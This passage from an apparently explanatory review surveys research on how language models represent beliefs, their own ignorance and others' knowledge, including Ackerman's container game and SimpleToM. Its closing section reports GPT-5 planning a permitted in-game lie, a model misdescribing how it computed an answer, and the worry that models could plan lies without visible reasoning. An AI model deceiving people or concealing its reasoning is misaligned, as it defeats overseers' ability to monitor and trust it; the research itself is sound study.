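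Models nevertheless store stated and inferred beliefs in much the same subspace. In base models, a subspace trained on one kind was 74–97% as effective on the other. Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback computes the inferred belief and then fills the slot that a stated belief fills directly. They didn't trace that step inside the model, so the connection between the two accounts is plausible but unproven.

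All three models with 3 billion parameters failed the test of inferring such beliefs, and all three with 7 billion passed it. The smaller Qwen model chose the right colour 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw had acted last, so it was partly just repeating the latest colour. Qwen was the only family in which a smaller model failed and a larger one passed, so these results don't establish a universal threshold. Examples in the prompt also improved performance, so some of the smaller models' failures may reflect how the researchers asked the question. Trott and colleagues, who tested many more models, found that performance improved gradually with size.

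### Paintings and old photographs

A slot and a switch could be useful for more than beliefs. A cup may be blue in reality but green in a painting, or it may have been green yesterday. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), tests whether models handle these cases in the same way. The title refers to the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory that readers set up a "mental space", in which things can differ from reality, when they read about a belief, picture, memory or hypothetical situation.

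They trained a switch on one kind of text, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and used it unchanged on others, including beliefs. They then calculated:

transfer = (success on other kinds − success of a random subspace) / (success on its own kind − success of a random subspace)

If a random subspace changes 30% of answers, and the trained one changes 100% on its own kind of text and 80% on another, the transfer is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1.0 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71. Transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3, each with about 3 billion parameters. These models are as small as those that failed to infer Carol's belief, but here the text states every colour, so they only had to keep the colours apart.

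Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count 0.7 as evidence of one shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon only just reached this threshold, and some of their individual runs fell below it. The models clearly share a good deal between kinds of text, but "one mechanism" somewhat overstates the result. There was no sign that belief was a special case. Its switch was no more distinct from the one for hypothetical situations than from those for other kinds, and painting transferred least well.

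Idil Sahin reached a similar conclusion with another method in her undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026). She compared how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. If someone photographs a marble in a basket and Anne then moves it to a box, the photograph still shows the marble in the basket, just as Sally still believes it is there. Questions about the photograph and about Sally's belief both require keeping an old state of the world apart from the present one, but only the question about Sally involves a mind.

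Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracks the difference between the old state and the present one. These heads influenced the answer whether the old state was preserved in a character's belief or in a photograph. Separate heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The photograph is a good control because it involves no mind but otherwise poses almost the same problem. Sahin's study is an undergraduate thesis on one model, which is not strong evidence by itself, but its result agrees with that of Steele and colleagues, who used different texts and measured something else.

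### A few sensitive parameters

Other researchers have looked for theory of mind in a model's parameters instead of its activations. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, *npj Artificial Intelligence*, August 2025) identified a very small set of parameters that matter for performance on theory-of-mind tasks. Steele and colleagues cite it as showing that perturbing those parameters worsens performance.

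The researchers explain this finding by a general mechanism rather than a part of the network devoted to other minds. According to a news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology, social reasoning in these models depends strongly on rotary positional encoding, which many transformers use to represent word positions. Before attention compares two words' vectors, this method rotates each vector by an angle that depends on the word's position, so the comparison reflects the distance between the words.

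Following a false-belief story requires knowing the order of events, and the labels that Prakash and colleagues found also depend on order. But almost everything else a language model does with a text depends on order too. Damage to the parameters that support position encoding would probably affect many other tasks, so their importance for theory of mind doesn't show that they are specific to it.

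### A general device or a theory of mind?

These results may mean that language models have a general mechanism for handling information that doesn't describe the present world, and that they use it for false-belief stories among other things. Sahin favours this view, and the results on paintings and hypothetical situations support it. If it is right, a model can pass the Sally-Anne task just by storing the object's old location under Sally's name, without representing her as having a mind.

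Another interpretation is that models build a theory of mind from this device. A theory of mind has to keep beliefs apart from reality somehow, and it could do so with parts that other tasks also use. It would count as a theory of mind if the model filled the slot based on what the person saw or heard, and used the contents to help explain what the person does.

There is some evidence for both connections. The lookback for observation links what a character sees to what the character knows, and the direction that Zhu and colleagues found using beliefs also affected predictions about actions. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) also presents evidence that language models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. That would be a natural use for a theory of mind, and it is harder to explain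 if the models merely store outdated facts.

The connection to action is the weaker of the two. Mistral's accuracy in predicting what an unaware character would do rose only to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the tests by Muchovej and colleagues, GPT-4o's predictions from beliefs also didn't fit its inferences about beliefs.

An experiment in the companion paper by Steele and colleagues suggests how such a mismatch could arise. The text gave an object's colour and a rule that blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on one subspace changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. Intervening on another changed the recipient every time but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, and the texts involved no beliefs. But if beliefs work the same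 way, a model could report Sally's belief correctly and still use a different location when predicting where she will look.

A decisive test would be to look for a component that a model needs for tracking beliefs but not for tracking what a photograph shows. The lookback for observation is the best candidate so far, but the model might also use it to work out what a security camera has recorded, in which case it would not be specific to beliefs.

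### Short stories and open models

All this evidence comes from short, artificial texts with one-word answers. Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories for which the model answered the questions correctly, so their account does not explain why it fails on others. Zhu and colleagues used the same collection of stories as Bortoletto and colleagues. In the study of Anna's cup, the models with 7 billion parameters passed the researchers' accuracy checks on only one of five sets of texts, although the model with 14 billion passed on all five. Order labels such as "first character" may not be enough for a novel or a long conversation, where a model would have to track many people whose beliefs change and are often vague.

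The models are also small by current standards, except for the largest Llama, and they answered without reasoning first. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on the test with Carol and the painters, but outsiders can't examine their activations, so they may use the same slot and switches or something quite different.

None of these experiments involves a user who states a false belief. In Nguyen and Salim's tests, many models checked the user's claim instead of answering the question. Such a model might still keep the user's belief separate from the facts, but select the facts when the question is about the belief.

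## A game that tests knowledge of one's own ignorance and of others'

A model that keeps a character's belief separate from the facts may still fail to use that belief when it has to act. Models' handling of their own ignorance is also hard to compare with their handling of other people's, because researchers have mostly studied the two with different tasks. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests both in one text-based game.

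### The rules and the payoffs

The language model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Each turn begins with a description of events in a room that contains a bag, a box and a basket. Characters put objects into these containers, move them, and leave or return. Everyone in the room knows what happens there, but someone outside learns only who enters or leaves. The description covers only what A can perceive, so it omits what happens in the room while A is away.

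The game's host then announces which player must name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, A can ask another player what a container holds, tell another player what one holds, or pass, and any player may lie. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing.

In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box while all four players are in the room. A leaves, some time passes, and the host announces that A will have to name the contents of the box. If A passes and later answers "apple", the team earns *p* points on average, where *p* is the probability that the apple is still there. If A asks B, who stayed and has good reason to be honest, A will answer correctly and the team will gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Asking therefore gives a higher average score only if *p* is below one half.

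In another scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag, and the host announces that B will have to name the contents of the bag. If A passes, B will say "apple" and earn nothing. If A tells B about the ball, the team gains half a point.

| Who must answer | Situation | Points if A passes | Points if A asks or tells |
|---|---|---|---|
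| A | A stayed in the room | 1 | 0.5 |
| A | A left and others stayed | *p* | 0.5 |
| B | B left and the contents changed | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | B left and the contents stayed the same | 1 | 0.5 |

Ackerman counted asking as the right action in the second row. He built four tasks from such situations to test whether the model recognises its own ignorance, recognises that B has missed a change, can tell B's false beliefs from B's true ones, and helps its teammate but not its opponents. A model that always chooses the same plausible action scores 50% on each task.

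### What the models did

The experiment included 28 models released since May 2024 and used 26 scenarios, each in ten variants with different objects and containers. Ten people also played each scenario once. Models without written reasoning had to state their action immediately. The first word ("Ask", "Tell" or "Pass") almost always decides whether the action is right, so these models had to choose in a single pass through their layers.

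Ackerman reports that, without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent models matched people at modelling the other players, but none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. People did about equally well on all the tasks. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task, and several matched people on the task about their own ignorance.

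The scores of individual models fit this pattern less closely. GPT-4o, which is more than a year older than GPT-5, chose the right action 90% of the time when it had to recognise that B had missed a change. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98% on that task but only 60% at distinguishing B's false beliefs from true ones. Models without written reasoning often took a penalty to tell B something B already believed. Of seven capable models for which Ackerman gives separate scores, only GPT-5.2 did well on both tasks, with 98% on each. The contrast between self and others is therefore clear only on the easier task.

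### Keeping track of beliefs in a single pass

Ackerman wrote more demanding scenarios to test whether models that succeed track beliefs. Some added events that changed nobody's knowledge, while others added changes in what a player knew or believed. For example, if someone takes an object out of the bag while B is away and later puts it back, B's belief becomes false and then true again.

Without written reasoning, the irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects, while the extra changes of belief lowered scores. Ackerman compares this to human working memory, which can hold only a few things at once, and suggests that the models track beliefs within a single pass. The order labels that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama are one way a model could do this. But a change in B's belief usually also involves a change in the container's contents, which adds another object the model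 could confuse with the right one. A model that tracked only objects might therefore show a similar decline.

### Ignorance, habit or a sensible bet?

Five of the seven capable models scored exactly 50% on the task about their own ignorance, which is what a model would get by always passing. Ackerman ran two controls that help explain this. In one, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, he kept the story but replaced the choice of action with a question that had a one-word answer. He asked whether the player knew for certain what the container held, whether B knew for certain, or what B believed it held. The table gives the average percentage of right answers for the seven capable models, except in the last column, which covers six of them.

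| Task | Action, from the story | Action, from the list | One-word question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ignorance | 53 | 92 | 62 |
| B has missed a change | 89 | 98 | 95 |
| B's false and true beliefs | 64 | 97 | 99.7 (false beliefs only) |

With the list, six of the seven models always chose correctly between asking and passing, so they understood the rules and had no fixed habit of passing. But this control also gave them a strong hint. When A had left the room, the list included what the container had held at that time and a note that things can happen while A is outside, which a model has to work out for itself in the story.

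A model could also lose marks for a sensible bet. The rules don't state how often players move objects, and each prompt contained only one scenario, so a model couldn't estimate this. If the other players replace the apple 30% of the time, passing earns 0.7 points on average and is the better choice. The tasks about B don't have this problem, because A has seen whether the contents changed.

The one-word question avoids the betting problem, because a player who is outside can't know the contents for certain, whatever the odds. The models still averaged only 62%, so sensible betting can't fully explain their low scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 52.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.5%.

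Even this question doesn't compare self and others fairly. The text describes any change that B misses, but it describes nothing while A is away, so the model has to realise that something may have happened anyway. A better comparison would be to ask whether B knows the contents for certain after leaving a room in which nothing then happened. If models wrongly answered "yes", their difficulty would be with unseen possibilities in general, not with reasoning about themselves.

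The weakest models seem to score poorly for yet another reason, which is that they have trouble using a known state of knowledge to choose the right move. Seven of them answered the one-word question about their own knowledge correctly 74% of the time, more often than the capable models did. But they scored only 39% on the corresponding task in the game, and only 49% when given the list. Their failures in the game are therefore weak evidence about whether they can represent ignorance.

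The human results are limited too, because the ten participants came from Slack channels about AI alignment, and Ackerman does not claim that they represent people in general. He uses their scores only to show that the scenarios are clear and the tasks possible. These participants may have been unusually quick to see what the designer intended, and other people might more often bet that the apple was still in the box. The study is a preprint by one researcher, who also decided which actions were right. There doesn't yet seem to be an independent replication with newer models.

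### A character called "you"

The model's ignorance in this game is real, because the text doesn't reveal what is in the box. But it differs from the gaps in knowledge that Kadavath and colleagues studied, such as not knowing the answer to a trivia question, which depend on what a model learned in training. The model couldn't have learned what C did with an imaginary apple from any amount of training. To recognise its ignorance, it has to apply the rules of the game to the character it plays, which any careful reader could also do from the outside.

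A model could therefore be good at one kind of self-knowledge and bad at the other. Ackerman showed that models often overlook what a character called "you" could have missed. This is compatible with the finding by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues that models' confidence strongly predicts whether they decline factual questions.

It isn't clear how much the word "you" matters. A researcher could test this by telling the same story about a character named Alice, again leaving out whatever she can't see, and asking whether Alice knows what is in the box. If models did much better on this version, the problem would lie in applying the rules to themselves. None of the four tasks includes this comparison. Ackerman did find that models that wrote "I" in their reasoning tended to do better than those that wrote "you", but models that very often used "I" tended to insist that they knew the answer. These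 are correlations, so the pronoun may not have caused the difference.

### Describing a belief and using it

The controls also show a gap between describing beliefs and using them. The capable models were right 99.7% of the time when asked what B believed, but they often failed to choose the right action when they had to tell true beliefs from false ones. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. The gap between the two is now a standard topic, with its own section in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

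Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best strategy wins every round, and random play averages 0. The researchers measured regret, which is how many fewer points per round a player scores than the best strategy. Random play therefore has a regret of 1.

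Meta's LLaMA-2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves but had a regret of 0.97, hardly better than random play. If it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted, its regret would have been 0.05. The high accuracy is not very impressive, because a language model can predict "Rock" after a long series of "Rock" just by continuing the pattern. Even when the prompt gave the opponent's actual next move, the newer Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs had a regret of 0.08.

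A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse pattern, with a regret of only 0.07 even though it predicted just 64% of the opponent's moves. It may have learned which of its own moves won without predicting the opponent at all. A model therefore doesn't need a theory of mind to play well against such a simple opponent or to predict its moves well.

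*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. A later version of the study included GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 50% expected from guessing.

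| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The gap is large, but the format may exaggerate it. The character never knows the important fact, so a model that always said she didn't know it would get full marks on the first question. Her action is always reasonable, so a model that disapproved whenever a story contained something bad would score close to zero on the last question. Scores far below 50% still show that many models judged Mary by the facts about the can rather than by what she knew.

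Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about Mary's knowledge into the prompt raised its accuracy from 67% to 97% on what she would do and from 25% to 84% on whether it was reasonable. A general instruction to think step by step raised these scores only to 77% and 39%. As with Ackerman's list, the model could use the character's state of knowledge once the prompt stated it, but often did not do so otherwise. GPT-4o, even when reminded of its own answer, reached only 42% on whether Mary's action was reasonable.

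### Newer models in teams

Two later studies suggest that the problem persists when newer models have to cooperate. In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents moved objects around a simulated house. Each agent had private information, could enter only some of the rooms and could send only a few messages. None of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini-Pro, succeeded in all three attempts at any of the hard tasks. They correctly answered 45% of questions about what another agent knew.

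The two figures are hard to compare, because a team can fail at any of many steps, while a question requires a single answer. The researchers also developed the hard tasks largely from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Flash did better at acting (42.5%) than at answering (27.5%). Better evidence comes from 40 failures that Juneja and colleagues examined by hand. They traced 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent passed on the location of a cabinet only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one.

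The other study comes closer to Ackerman's question, because players have to account for their own ignorance as well as their partner's. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model must pick the same word without communicating. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If both know each other's profession, the expected choice is "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of "fabric". If neither knows, it is "bicycle", the only word connected with neither profession.

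Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect in the first two situations, but did poorly in the last one unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the 14 models did much worse. When neither player knew the other, most failures happened because a player chose the word for its own profession. Choosing "stitches" instead of "bicycle" would also be defensible, since the players might agree on it if both looked for a less specialised word. Rocca and colleagues used only ten sets of words and no human players, so we don't know how often people would find the expected answer.

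### What written reasoning reveals

In the container game, written reasoning often helped models recognize what they did not know. After C put an apple in the box and A left, GPT-5 passed when it had to act without reasoning first. When it could reason, it wrote that the players still in the room could have moved things, and it asked B. This is not introspection by Lindsey's criterion of internality, because the model works out its ignorance in text that anyone could read. But that also makes the text useful for transparency. An overseer can see the step, and the model's failure without written reasoning suggests that the text contributed to the choice. By contrast, Claude explained how it had added two numbers only after answering, and it described a method it had not used.

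The reasoning text can also help distinguish errors that look the same if you see only the model's actions. Ackerman published DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in three very similar scenarios in which the player leaves the room. The model asked B in one and passed in the other two. In one of these, it cited the rule that an absent player isn't told about changes, but concluded that nothing had changed because the scenario described no change. In the other, it wrote "I can't be sure if the brick is still there", compared the point it would earn by passing and being right with the half point for asking, and passed on the guess that the brick was still there. Both passes count as errors, but only the first clearly shows a failure to recognise ignorance.

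Reasoning in words doesn't guarantee that a model accounts for what others know. In another story from Gu and colleagues, Emily's toolbox contains a hidden venomous snake, and GPT-4o has to predict what her neighbour will do. It reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, but its reasoning didn't address how the neighbour could know about it. Rocca and colleagues also found many cases in which a model correctly described what both players knew and still chose the wrong word, so an overseer who checked only the description would have missed the error.

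Written reasoning also made models better at exploiting others' beliefs. If C correctly believes that the bag holds an apple, a lie loses A's team half a point but can deny the opponents a whole one. In one such case, GPT-5's chat version chose to pass when it had to act immediately, but after writing out its reasoning it told C that the bag held a brick. The rules allow such lies, and the plan was visible in the written reasoning. In Ackerman's experiment, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. He thinks this may be due to training that shapes their character. If future models can plan such lies without writing out their reasoning, reading what they write will no longer be enough to detect them.
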